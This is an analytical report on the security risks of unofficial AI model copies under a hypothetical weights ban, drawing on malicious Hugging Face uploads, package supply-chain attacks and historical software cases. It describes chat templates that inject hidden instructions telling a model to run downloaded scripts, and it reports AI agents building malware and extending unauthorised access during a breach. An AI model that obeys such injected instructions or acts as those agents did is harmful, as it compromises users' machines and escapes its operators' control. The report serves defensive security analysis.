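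Judging by the dates of the two loader flaws, a server that loads strangers' weight files with a frozen version of PyTorch would become unsafe within about a year. If attackers took an interest in the next serious flaw, the server's owner might have only hours or days after disclosure to disconnect it. If strangers can reach a server over the internet, it would be sensible to plan its removal before the freeze.

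A ban might also reduce the number of people looking for flaws. Zhou found both loader flaws, so the public record can depend heavily on one person. Without maintainers to receive reports, or rewards for making them, some researchers would move to other software. Published flaws would then become rarer and *N*(*t*) would rise more slowly, but the code would be no safer, and users would know less about it. The 11 minutes that agents needed for MONAI Label make it much harder to believe than it was years ago that attackers would lose interest at the same rate as researchers.

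Old software eventually becomes difficult to run, which limits the harm. TorchServe's installation instructions stop at version 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and at version 6.1 of ROCm, AMD's equivalent. New chips generally need newer versions. As old machines fail, some users will give up the frozen framework, which will reduce the number of exposed machines. Others will run small models on ordinary processors, which don't need CUDA or ROCm. Users who want to run the old framework on a new graphics chip will have to find an unofficial build that supports the chip.

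## Are unofficial copies more dangerous than official ones?

Unofficial copies are almost certainly more dangerous than official ones, but nobody has measured by how much. The danger also depends on where the copy comes from. Weights from a stranger's page on Hugging Face lack the developer's guarantee, but the company removes malicious files when people report them, which users of an anonymous mirror site can't count on. Most of the evidence comes from strangers' uploads to Hugging Face, so it probably understates the danger of unsupervised sources.

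### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five contained malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The uploaders claimed that all five had been stripped of the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Their names included words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", and three also included "cyber".

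Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part that the software for running GGUF models never reads, so the model worked normally. The program was a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer. It could steal browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and switch on the webcam.

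The hidden trojan ran only if the user started it. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November, so anyone who inspected them before then would have found nothing wrong. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

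The other three models, from an account called timdedid, were identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false instruction for the model to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and was running in an agent with permission to run commands. Malspark never recovered the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

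Malspark's method checked for suspicious templates and for extra data attached to the files. It could not detect a backdoor in the weights. It also counted only models online that day, so it left out malicious models Hugging Face had already removed. The true number of dangerous models on the site is therefore at least five, and possibly much larger.

Other checks would have missed even these. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many language models are bigger than that. An earlier large survey of GGUF templates, Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read a template but not to detect a program attached to the end. The safetensors loader now refuses files with leftover data, which prevents programs from being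 hidden this way in that format.

### A small share of files, a large number of downloads

Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, but most of those repositories have nothing to do with GGUF. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, which raises the share to about one in 45,000.

A narrower comparison, with "uncensored" models, is more informative for a ban. The developers of the original models don't offer uncensored versions, so people who want one have to trust a stranger. Users of banned weights would be in much the same position. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July. If the number was similar in November, about one in 1,300 of them was malicious,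 roughly 35 times the share among GGUF repositories as a whole. This figure is rough because the two counts come from different months and the labels may not match exactly.

The number of malicious files is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since one popular fake can reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones. In May 2026, somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model onto a page called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added a program that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake appeared among the site's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That is more than 80 times the total downloads for Malspark's five.

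The number of downloads can be higher than the number of people affected, however, because one company's server may fetch the same file every time it restarts, and an attacker can run a program that downloads a model repeatedly to make it look popular. Malspark counted 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims" in its headline, although Düzgün writes in the text that the number of users affected could be lower. Nobody knows how many users ran the PowerShell line.

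### How long the fakes stayed up

Three other campaigns from 2026 used fake models that ran code directly, without waiting for the user to paste a command.

The biggest attack began in September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of which posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attacker wanted servers with graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. If a server's owner had allowed models to run their own Python code, the mining program started before any weights loaded. The most popular fake was downloaded 28,412 times, though it contained no model.

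Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. Pluto Security estimated the attacker's main earnings at about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. There is little other direct evidence that fake models infected anybody.

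An AI agent ran a smaller campaign on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports findings by the security company JFrog. The agent uploaded a fake Llama model designed to steal passwords and keys, and 14 seconds later the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a fake Mistral model, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had lost data.

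| Fake models | Time online | Downloads or victims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 copy, March 2026 | Three days | 108 downloads |
| Qwen2 copies, September and October 2026 | Up to two months, with one copy still up on 31 October | More than 32,000 downloads |
| Llama and Mistral copies, November 2026 | Less than a day | No known victim |
| Malspark's five, November 2026 | A week at most | 2,807 downloads by the time of removal |

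*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the source for the March case, found that every scanner on the site either reported no problem or had not yet finished. The scanners also missed Pluto Security's most popular fake. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert for Malspark's five files. Outside researchers found all of these files, and Hugging Face's main contribution was to take them down.

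Removing a model from one site also leaves any copies on other sites available. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five of Malspark's models, but Cornelißen found that a copy of one was still available from Ollama, a popular service for running models at home. The copy's page showed 173 downloads.

### When the official copy is the bad one

Attackers can put their code into an official package instead of making a fake one, as they have done with several machine learning packages since 2022.

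PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds for people who want the newest changes. In December 2022, these builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own store. An outsider registered the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), and users' installation tools fetched the outsider's version. That version collected files and information about the computer and sent them to a remote address. PyTorch (2022) told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December to remove it immediately. The outsider later denied any malicious intent and said the data was gone, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

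Two years later, attackers got a cryptocurrency miner into official releases of Ultralytics, the library behind many YOLO models. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week.

LiteLLM, a program that lets a company send requests to many AI models, suffered two such attacks in 2026. It is an attractive target because it stores the keys to all of those models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the March attack to an access token stolen through Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws. The attackers used the token to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

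The October attack was possible because LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a master key in May. They noticed and removed it but never cancelled it. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company explains that an attacker used the key on 10 October to gain control of all its code repositories. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, and the attacker used one stolen account to request a release and another to approve it.

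As a result, LiteLLM's own systems built and signed the malicious version (Cornelißen 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). A user who carefully checked where the package came from would have concluded it was genuine.

Attackers can also target the hub itself, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset and spent a weekend extending their access. With deeper access, they might have replaced official weights on the developers' pages.

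| Official source | Time before anyone noticed | Who could recall bad copies |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly builds, December 2022 | About five days | PyTorch and PyPI |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Less than a day | Ultralytics and PyPI |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 69 minutes | LiteLLM and PyPI |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Roughly a weekend | Hugging Face, which found none to recall |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 80 minutes | LiteLLM, PyPI and the container registries |

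Sources give conflicting times for the March quarantine. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, say that the first bad version appeared at 10:39 UTC and that both versions were live for about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48 and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. Shi's AI Notebook, in *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, counts 46,996 downloads, but only for the shorter period, so the figure may miss some downloads if the later quarantine time is correct.

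### Prevention and recall

An attack on an official channel can reach far more people than a fake copy can. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads of the October version of LiteLLM. It was on PyPI for 103 minutes, so people and automated systems downloaded it about 475 times a minute. By comparison, Malspark's five models took most of a week to reach 2,807 downloads.

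This shows the value of quick removal, though it also seems to count against official channels. If downloads had continued at the same pace for a week, about as long as the oldest of Malspark's five stayed up, the total would have been 4.8 million, nearly 100 times as many. The pace would probably have dropped as warnings spread, but the owners' ability to withdraw the release within two hours must still have spared a very large number of machines.

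The attack was discovered quickly partly through luck. Researchers at FutureSearch found it in March because a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until their system crashed. Better-written malware might have lasted longer. But a popular package has thousands of users who might see something go wrong, and many of them know how to investigate. A mirror site with 50 visitors a month is much less likely to have a visitor who notices a problem.

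It also helped that more than one organisation could act. According to Integrity360, the March attackers flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used a maintainer's stolen account to close it as "not planned". PyPI, which didn't depend on that account, blocked the package 54 minutes later. On a mirror site, the person who receives the complaint may be the one who altered the file.

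Recalling a package doesn't recover what it has already stolen. Martin reports that within four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. According to Corgea (2026), passwords and keys stolen by a package that was online for a few hours at most in March were still a concern in August.

Official channels do prevent some attacks. To publish one bad version of LiteLLM, an attacker had to find a leaked key, take over several accounts and spend 11 days inside the company's systems. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models needed only new accounts, and could open more after each removal. This difference is hard to quantify because nobody publishes a count of failed attempts. The effect of recall is easier to measure, and on the evidence of 2026 it is at least as important as prevention. The signature, the approval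 rule and the scanners each failed in at least one case, while removal worked within hours for official packages and usually within days for fakes.

A ban would therefore damage security most if it removed the people who can recall a bad copy. It would do less damage if it removed only the developers' pages and left Hugging Face free to police other uploads. This is unlikely for banned weights, though, because a law against distributing a model would also forbid Hugging Face to host copies. The copies would move to sites whose operators had already decided to ignore the law.

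Users who installed a package before the ban and never update it can't receive a poisoned update. If LiteLLM had ended in September 2026, nobody would have installed the October version. Unofficial copies endanger people who need a new download: newcomers, people who replace a computer, and those who want a modified or compressed version of a model they already have.

### Old names under new owners

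People may still trust the name of a deleted account. Hugging Face identifies each model by its account name and model name, and many programs use that pair to download the model automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that an outsider could register a deleted account's name, upload a different model under the old model's name and wait for those programs to download it. The team used this method to run its own code on cloud services from Google and Microsoft.

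These were researchers' tests, so they don't show how often criminals use the method. A ban would create unusually good conditions for it, because a hub might have to delete the accounts of well-known developers all at once while thousands of programs and tutorials went on using their names. A user whose program fetched a model by one of those names wouldn't have chosen an unofficial source or even known about the change.

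It is also one of the easiest dangers to prevent. The hub can reserve the deleted names forever, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require it to distribute any banned files. Users can protect themselves by setting their programs to fetch one exact version of a model. A stranger's new repository won't contain that version, so the download will fail. However, a stranger could also take over a developer's web address if it lapses, and somebody has to keep paying to renew it.

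### What piracy can show

People have obtained films, music and software from unofficial sources for decades, so piracy is the closest thing to a long record of what happens when they do. But people who use pirate sites may differ from people who don't. They may click on more advertisements, ignore more warnings or share a computer with careless relatives, so any extra malware on their machines may not all come from pirate sites.

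Rahul Telang, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to address this problem in *Does Online Piracy Make Computers Insecure?* (2018). He followed about 250 volunteers over time, who let researchers record the websites they visited and the files on their home computers. He found that when users doubled the time they spent on sites with pirated content, the number of malware files on their machines rose by about 20 percent.

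If that relationship holds over a wide range, malware grows with time on these sites as

*M* ∝ *t*^0.26

because 2^0.26 is about 1.2. Ten times as much time on pirate sites would then mean about 1.8 times as much malware. That is a real effect, but a fairly modest one. It also can't describe somebody who starts from zero, since twice nothing is still nothing, and a ban would move many people from no unofficial downloads to their first.

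A panel lets researchers compare a person's computer in one month with the same computer in another, which removes the effect of any constant difference between people, such as how cautious they are. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of other things that change at the same time. Somebody with a lot of free evenings one month may visit more pirate sites and also install more games, and the games may be what infects the machine. Telang also found no sign that heavier users of pirate sites were more likely to have antivirus software, so they didn't seem to make up for the extra risk.

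The kind of user also matters on model hubs. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a December campaign aimed at people looking for cheats for games such as Roblox. Attackers choose these people because people looking for cheats expect an odd download from an unknown author. Malspark's two attackers probably chose users of uncensored models for the same reason.

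A ban would change who uses unofficial copies. Today, most careful people can avoid strangers' copies, at least of the original weights. If the official source disappeared, some of them would start using unofficial copies too. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 careless users each have a 5 percent chance of infection per year, and that a ban adds 9,000 careful users with a 1 percent chance. The average risk falls from 5 percent to 1.4 percent, but yearly infections rise from 50 to 140. Researchers who measured only the average risk after the ban could wrongly conclude that unofficial copies had become safer.

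Piracy is also an imperfect guide because many pirate sites earn money from advertisements, and some of the malware comes through those advertisements rather than the films. A person who downloads a weight file through a file-sharing network and checks its hash against a trustworthy record avoids both malicious advertisements and altered files. Nobody can check a film this way if its studio never published a hash. On the other hand, a film file normally only plays, while a model may write code, suggest commands or operate other programs, which gives an attacker more ways to use it.

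### The missing infection rate

No one has measured an infection rate for banned model files, so any percentage cited in the debate over a ban is a guess. No general ban on weights exists for researchers to study, and none of the campaigns on Hugging Face produced a reliable count of infected machines.

A guess can at least be explicit about what it assumes. The expected number of infections is

*I* = *Dsq*

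where *D* is the number of downloads from unofficial sources, *s* is the share of those downloads that are malicious, and *q* is the chance that a malicious download actually infects a machine. The last number depends heavily on the attack. For the Mir2k models, it is the chance that a person runs a strange command, and for Pluto Security's fakes, it is the chance that a server lets a model run its own code.

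Removal affects *s* directly. The number of malicious files on a site at any time is roughly the number that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks they stay up. Malspark's five were all about a week old or less, so, very roughly, five such files arrive each week and stay up for a week. If nobody removed them for a year, about 260 would build up. Among 6,500 non-malicious uncensored models, that would raise the malicious share from one in 1,300 to about one in 26.

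If 100,000 downloads were spread evenly over the files, and each malicious download had a 10 percent chance of causing an infection, the supervised site would produce about eight infections and the unsupervised one almost 400. These figures are based on a single week, two attackers and an invented value of *q*, so they aren't a forecast. Attackers might also give up on a small black market, or find it more attractive because nobody interferes. But the calculation suggests that the gap between supervised and unsupervised copies could be much larger than the gap between official and unofficial copies on Hugging Face.

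Researchers could measure part of this without waiting for a ban, because developers have already withdrawn some models and copies remain on other sites. They could collect the hashes of those copies, compare them with the hashes of the originals, and examine the copies that differ. They may not need to download much. Cornelißen identified the malicious copy on Ollama from the hash in its public listing, without downloading the model.

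## What happened when other software lost its official channels?

Nobody has measured an infection rate for banned models, but other programs have lost their official channels or had ones that users could barely reach. The outcomes in five well-known cases ranged from more than 100 million people installing infected apps to the replacement overtaking the original.

### XcodeGhost and the slow download

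Xcode is the program developers use to build iPhone apps. Apple offers it for free, but in 2015 the file was nearly 3 gigabytes and Apple's servers were slow to reach from China. 9to5Mac's *Apple to offer local Xcode downloads in China* (2015) quotes Apple executive Phil Schiller as saying the download took 25 minutes in the United States and perhaps three times as long in China. To save time, many Chinese developers followed strangers' links to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service.

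Some of those copies contained malware called XcodeGhost. Antiy's *Analysis and Review of Xcode Unofficial Supply Chain Pollution Incident (XcodeGhost)* (2015) traces the first link to a forum post of 16 March 2015. On another forum, the attacker added the link to a 2012 post so that the link looked old and trustworthy.

The attack exploited a late step in building an app, when a program called a linker joins the developer's code to Apple's standard components. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* explains that the attacker added a file disguised as one of those components. The company's follow-up, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, describes a changed setting that made the linker put this file into every app. The developers' own code stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malware.

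The finished apps sent the phone's name, language and network type to the attacker, who could also make the apps show messages or open web addresses. Apple's reviewers let them into the App Store, probably because ordinary advertising and statistics modules behave similarly.

Tencent's security team discovered the malware in September, six months after the first post. Estimates of the number of infected apps ranged from Antiy's 692 to more than 4,000. Apple's figures are probably the best, since it could see the whole store, and they came out years later in its court case with the games company Epic. SecurityWeek's *XcodeGhost Malware Discovered in 2015 Impacted 128 Million iOS Users* reports that Apple counted over 2,500 apps with 203 million downloads. The average was about 81,000 downloads per app, so one developer's impatience could affect tens of thousands of people. According to 9to5Mac,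 55 percent of the affected customers were in China and about 18 million were in the United States.

Most of these people lost very little, because the malware didn't appear to target passwords or other sensitive data. The clean-up was fairly quick. Baidu deleted the altered copies, Amazon shut down the attacker's servers, and Apple removed infected apps and told their developers to rebuild them. Apple considered emailing all 128 million customers but seems to have decided against it. Dark Reading reports that the security company FireEye later found infected apps still in use at 210 American organisations, where they tried to contact the attacker's servers more than 28,000 times in four weeks.

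The developers could easily have checked their copies. The altered versions failed Apple's signature test. AppleInsider's *After China malware infiltration, Apple helps developers* notes that anyone who ran one must have switched off Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that performs the test. Apple's *Validating Your Version of Xcode* (2015) gives a one-line command that checks any copy, even one from a USB stick.

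No government had banned Xcode, so this case can't show how people react to a law. But it does show that an obstacle as small as an extra 50 minutes can drive skilled professionals to unofficial copies, and weight files are often many times larger than Xcode. An altered coding model could also spread harm as the altered Xcode did, by adding a flaw to each program it helped to write, though that flaw would be in the source code, where a careful reviewer might see it.

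### Telegram's forks in Iran and Russia

Telegram is a messaging app with public code, so other people can build their own versions (forks) that connect to the same servers. *Censorship and Collateral Damage* (Kargar and McManamen, 2018) reports that an estimated 40 million Iranians used Telegram when Iran's judiciary ordered internet providers to block it in late April 2018. Internet Monitor reports that the Iranian app store Cafe Bazaar soon removed the official app. The store kept offering two Iranian forks, Hotgram and Telegram Talaeii ("Golden Telegram"). By July, an Iranian prosecutor had put their combined users at 30 million.

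Both forks sent their traffic through servers in Iran, where state agencies could access it. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Why Did Telegram Warn Users That Iranian Versions of the Telegram App* (2018) found that the forks also hid channels the government disliked, including the BBC's Persian service. Iranian researchers reported that Talaeii could steal Telegram's login codes. Experts at Cisco classed the apps as "greyware", software that is suspicious but not malicious enough to count as malware.

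In the summer of 2018, the Center asked Telegram to warn the forks' users, but Telegram took another five months to do it. On 15 December, people who logged on to either app saw a message saying the app was unsafe. Telegram could show the message because the forks still depended on its servers. Google later removed both apps from its store.

The forks' makers probably had state support. Radio Farda's *Lawmaker Says Iran Behind Bogus Messaging Apps, Banned By Google* reports that the member of parliament Nassrollah Pezhmanfar claimed two ministries had spent 4 trillion rials on the apps, worth $90 million at the official exchange rate but about $25 million on the open market. Pezhmanfar was a hardliner attacking a government he thought too soft, and the communications minister had earlier denied helping the apps. But other Iranian politicians had linked the apps to the security services.

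In March 2020, the security researcher Bob Diachenko found an unprotected server with 42 million records of Iranian Telegram accounts, including usernames and phone numbers. Comparitech, which worked with him, reports that the data was open to anyone for about 11 days and that at least one person copied it to a hacker forum. The server displayed a white eagle and the words "Welcome to the Hunting System". The National's *Iran is using chat apps to spy on its citizens, researchers say* reports that an Iranian researcher connected the server to a man with links to Charming Kitten, a hacking group that security companies associate with the Iranian government.

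Telegram said that the records came from the forks, but this isn't certain. Telegram had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else, and at least some of the records belonged to active users of the official app. Telegram's explanation was that a malicious fork can copy its user's whole contact list, which exposes friends who never installed it. This would also help explain why there were more records than fork users.

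Some of this harm would have happened without a ban. In 2016, two years before the ban, hackers identified the phone numbers of 15 million Iranian Telegram users, probably with help from phone companies. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, also saw attackers target Iranian users with fake login pages and malicious apps starting in 2017.

Many Iranians avoided the forks and reached the official app through VPNs, which carry a user's traffic around a block. In 2019, Radio Farda reported that Telegram was still said to have more than 30 million users in Iran. That number can't be compared directly with the 30 million for the forks, because fork users also had Telegram accounts. Still, the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Official Admits to “Defeated” Attempt to Move Iranians Over* reports that an Iranian official conceded defeat in the effort to move people to state-sponsored messaging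 apps.

Much of this happened again in Russia in 2026. The communications regulator began a nationwide ban on Telegram on 10 February, while Telega, a Russian company's fork of the app, was gaining users. Telega Research, an anonymous group that reverse-engineered the fork, accused it of malicious behaviour and cited earlier evidence of ties to VK, which owns a state-backed rival messenger. After being removed from the App Store, Telega announced that it would shut down on 1 July. Antipov (2026) reports in *Телега закроется 1 июля* that its developers claimed an audience of several million and blamed the shutdown on legal requirements that an unofficial client couldn't meet.

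Telega's audience was much smaller than Telegram's. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, Telegram had over 94 million Russian users in the first quarter of 2026, only about 1.5 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. But the hardest blocking came just after that, in early April, when Telegram's availability to Russians without a VPN fell to 5 percent.

Both bans were real prohibitions, but Telegram's owner kept maintaining the official app from abroad, so they are a better guide to an AI ban in one country, where people could still reach foreign registries and hubs through a VPN, than to a worldwide one. Iran's case is also unusual because the state that banned the official app apparently supplied the altered copies. A government that banned AI models for fear of a catastrophe would have no obvious reason to keep people using them, although its police might plant altered copies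 to identify people who still did.

### Tornado Cash under sanctions

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that makes payments hard to trace. Users put money into a common pool and later withdraw it to a different account. The pools are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody can switch off, but most people need a web page to use them. When a user makes a deposit, the web page creates a secret called a deposit note, and anyone who has the note can withdraw the money.

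In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions that forbade Americans to deal with Tornado Cash, because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder stolen money. The official website went offline. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers within days. GitHub restored the code in September, after the Treasury said Americans could legally publish it. Prosecutors still eventually charged all three founders.

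The project's token holders kept it going through a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Anyone with enough tokens could propose a change, which took effect if the voters approved it. Many users reached the web page through IPFS, a file-sharing network that no single company controls.

Tornado Cash's voters approved a malicious proposal in May 2023. It contained a hidden function that the attacker later used to create more votes than all the genuine votes combined. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that this gave the attacker complete control of the voting system. According to Fortune (2023), the attacker took more than $1 million and then proposed to hand control back.

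It happened again less than a year later, this time to the web page. ForkLog's *Backdoor Discovered in IPFS Version of Tornado Cash* traces the malicious code to a proposal a developer submitted on 1 January 2024. Protos' *Tornado Cash funds ‘at risk’ after hacker injects malicious code* identifies the developer as a pseudonymous contributor called Butterfly Effects. SoS-VO's *Malicious Code in Tornado Cash Governance Proposal Puts User Funds at Risk* describes how the page sent users' deposit notes to a private server for nearly two months after voters approved the proposal.

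In February, a researcher known as Gas404 exposed the backdoor code in Tornado Cash. Risky Business News' *Backdoor code found in Tornado Cash* (2024) reports that thieves had already used it to steal deposits, while Protos wrote only that the money might be at risk. There is no reliable count of the victims or their losses. Checkmarx, a security software vendor, judged that an average user would have found the code very hard to detect.

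Checking the file against its IPFS address wouldn't have exposed the malicious code. IPFS calculates a file's address from its contents, so the check only confirms that a person received the file belonging to that address, and here that was the malicious file the voters had approved. LiteLLM's users faced the same problem in October 2026, when the company's own systems signed a malicious release, but people noticed within about 80 minutes. The Tornado Cash code went unnoticed for roughly a thousand times as long, although LiteLLM also had far more professional users who might see something odd.

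It is hard to know how much the sanctions were to blame, since an insider can betray any project and the code had been back on GitHub for more than a year. However, because of the sanctions, the people who knew the software best had left or were tied up in court, and other experts had good reason not to be seen helping.

This is the closest of the five cases to a ban on AI software, since a government acted against the software itself and people kept using it. The biggest difference is that one stolen note can be worth thousands of dollars, while most people's copies of a language model give access to nothing so valuable. An AI agent with its owner's passwords would be a more tempting target.

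### TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt

TrueCrypt was a free program for encrypting disks. In May 2014 its anonymous developers abandoned it, warned that it might contain unfixed security problems, and published a final version that could only open existing encrypted disks. The last full version, 7.1a, dated from February 2012. Volunteers kept copies of that version online and listed their hashes, so users could still download it and check that their copy was genuine.

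Many people kept using TrueCrypt. gHacks' *VeraCrypt 1.15 fixes two recently reported TrueCrypt vulnerabilities* attributes this mainly to convenience and to a security audit that had found no major critical flaws. In September 2015, James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero reported two flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, the part of the program that works inside the operating system. The flaws had been in version 7.1a for more than three and a half years, and the audit had missed them.

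The worse flaw let an attacker with an ordinary account place an encrypted disk over an existing drive letter, such as C:, and make Windows use their files. INCIBE's *CVE-2015-7358* (2017) rates it 7.8 out of 10. The other, according to Tenable's *CVE-2015-7359*, gave access to encrypted disks that other users of the same computer had opened. Neither flaw broke the encryption, and an attacker first needed access to an account on the machine. But malware often has that access already, and Gheorghe (2015), in *TrueCrypt Vulnerabilities Allow System Compromise, Researchers Warn*, explains that it could use the flaws to gain administrator privileges.

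A French developer, Mounir Idrassi, had started a fork called VeraCrypt in 2013. It inherited the same driver code, and Openwall (2015) lists version 1.14, the latest at the time, as vulnerable to both flaws. Version 1.15 fixed them within days. VeraCrypt had also fixed most of the problems from the earlier audit. Nobody fixed the two flaws in TrueCrypt, so its remaining users, whose number is unknown, stayed vulnerable for as long as they used it.

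These users might also have waited a long time for a warning if they relied on a vulnerability catalogue instead of following the fork. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates its entry for the first flaw to October 2017, two years after VeraCrypt fixed it.

In 2014 it wasn't obvious which fork to follow. A rival called CipherShed had the same two flaws, and its development later gradually stopped. VeraCrypt had an identifiable maintainer backed by a company, IDRIX. This mattered because 64-bit Windows normally won't load a driver without a recognised signature, which a company can obtain far more easily than an anonymous volunteer. Machine learning frameworks mostly rely on the chip maker's driver, so a fork of PyTorch wouldn't face this barrier.

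Nobody had outlawed TrueCrypt, which limits what the case can show about a ban. But it is technically very similar to a frozen framework, because the old version kept working, researchers kept finding flaws in it, and safety depended on whether users moved to a fork.

### youtube-dl and yt-dlp

youtube-dl is a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. On 23 October 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America sent GitHub a notice that the program broke an American law against getting around copy protection. GitHub removed it, along with a number of forks. One complaint was that the program's built-in tests used songs by well-known artists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the developers, who replaced those tests, and GitHub restored the project on 16 November, after 24 days.

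The project's own website and its entry in the Python Package Index stayed up, so users could always get an official copy, but strangers uploaded other copies anyway. As a joke at GitHub's expense, one protester used a quirk of the site to make the code appear at an address belonging to GitHub's own collection of legal notices. An attacker could have used the same trick to make a malicious copy look official.

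No widely used malicious replacement came to light during those 24 days. Slow maintenance was a bigger problem for youtube-dl. In early 2021, other developers started yt-dlp from an earlier fork that had stalled. YouTube often changes its site in ways that break downloaders, so users could quickly tell which project was keeping up. Linux distributions began to offer yt-dlp, and it became the recognised successor even though youtube-dl still existed.

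The difference affected security in 2024. Both programs had a flaw that could let a malicious site save a dangerous file where the user expected a video or subtitles. yt-dlp's maintainers fixed it in a normal release at the start of July. youtube-dl's maintainers added the fix to their experimental builds, but they hadn't published a numbered release since December 2021, so people who installed the newest numbered version still had the flaw.

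Record companies later sued the German firm that hosted youtube-dl's website, and the site went offline after a Hamburg court ruled for them in 2023. By then the code was back on GitHub and most active users had an alternative.

Of the five cases, this is the least like an AI ban. The first removal was short, and nobody threatened ordinary users or made it a crime to maintain the program. People also moved to yt-dlp because their old downloader stopped working, whereas a model on a private disk will answer questions just as well in ten years. Its users are more likely to keep using it, as many TrueCrypt users did with their old software.

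### Why some forks stayed safe

| Case | Time before discovery | People affected | Could maintainers work openly? | Was there one recognised successor? | Could users verify copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XcodeGhost | Six months | 128 million | Yes, at Apple | Not needed | Yes, but developers skipped the check |
| Telegram in Iran | Months for the forks, days for the exposed server | 30 million fork users, 42 million records | Yes, abroad | No | Yes for the official app |
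| Tornado Cash | Nearly two months | Unknown | Only at legal risk | Yes, the voters' version | Yes, but the approved version was malicious |
| TrueCrypt | Over three and a half years for the flaws | Unknown | Yes, at VeraCrypt | Yes, eventually | Yes |
| youtube-dl | No major incident | None known | Yes | Yes, yt-dlp | Yes |

The ability to verify copies doesn't explain why some cases turned out better than others. Xcode had the simplest check but the most victims. A check protects people best when the computer runs it automatically and they have no reason to turn it off. Even then, it only confirms who approved a file, not whether they were right to approve it.

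A recognised successor is more useful. Forshaw's findings reached VeraCrypt's users quickly because it was clear who should fix the flaws and where the corrected version would appear. Iranians had no such successor, and the two most prominent candidates were ones they should have avoided. But if everyone trusts the same successor, an attacker needs to corrupt only that one. Tornado Cash's voters, for example, gave Butterfly Effects a way to reach everyone who used the IPFS page.

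Open maintenance fits the pattern better, and it doesn't seem to require real names. yt-dlp's founder used a pseudonym, as Butterfly Effects did. But yt-dlp's developers could publish every change on GitHub, where any programmer could examine it and complain without legal risk. Outsiders could read Tornado Cash's code too, but far fewer had a reason to get involved after the arrests.

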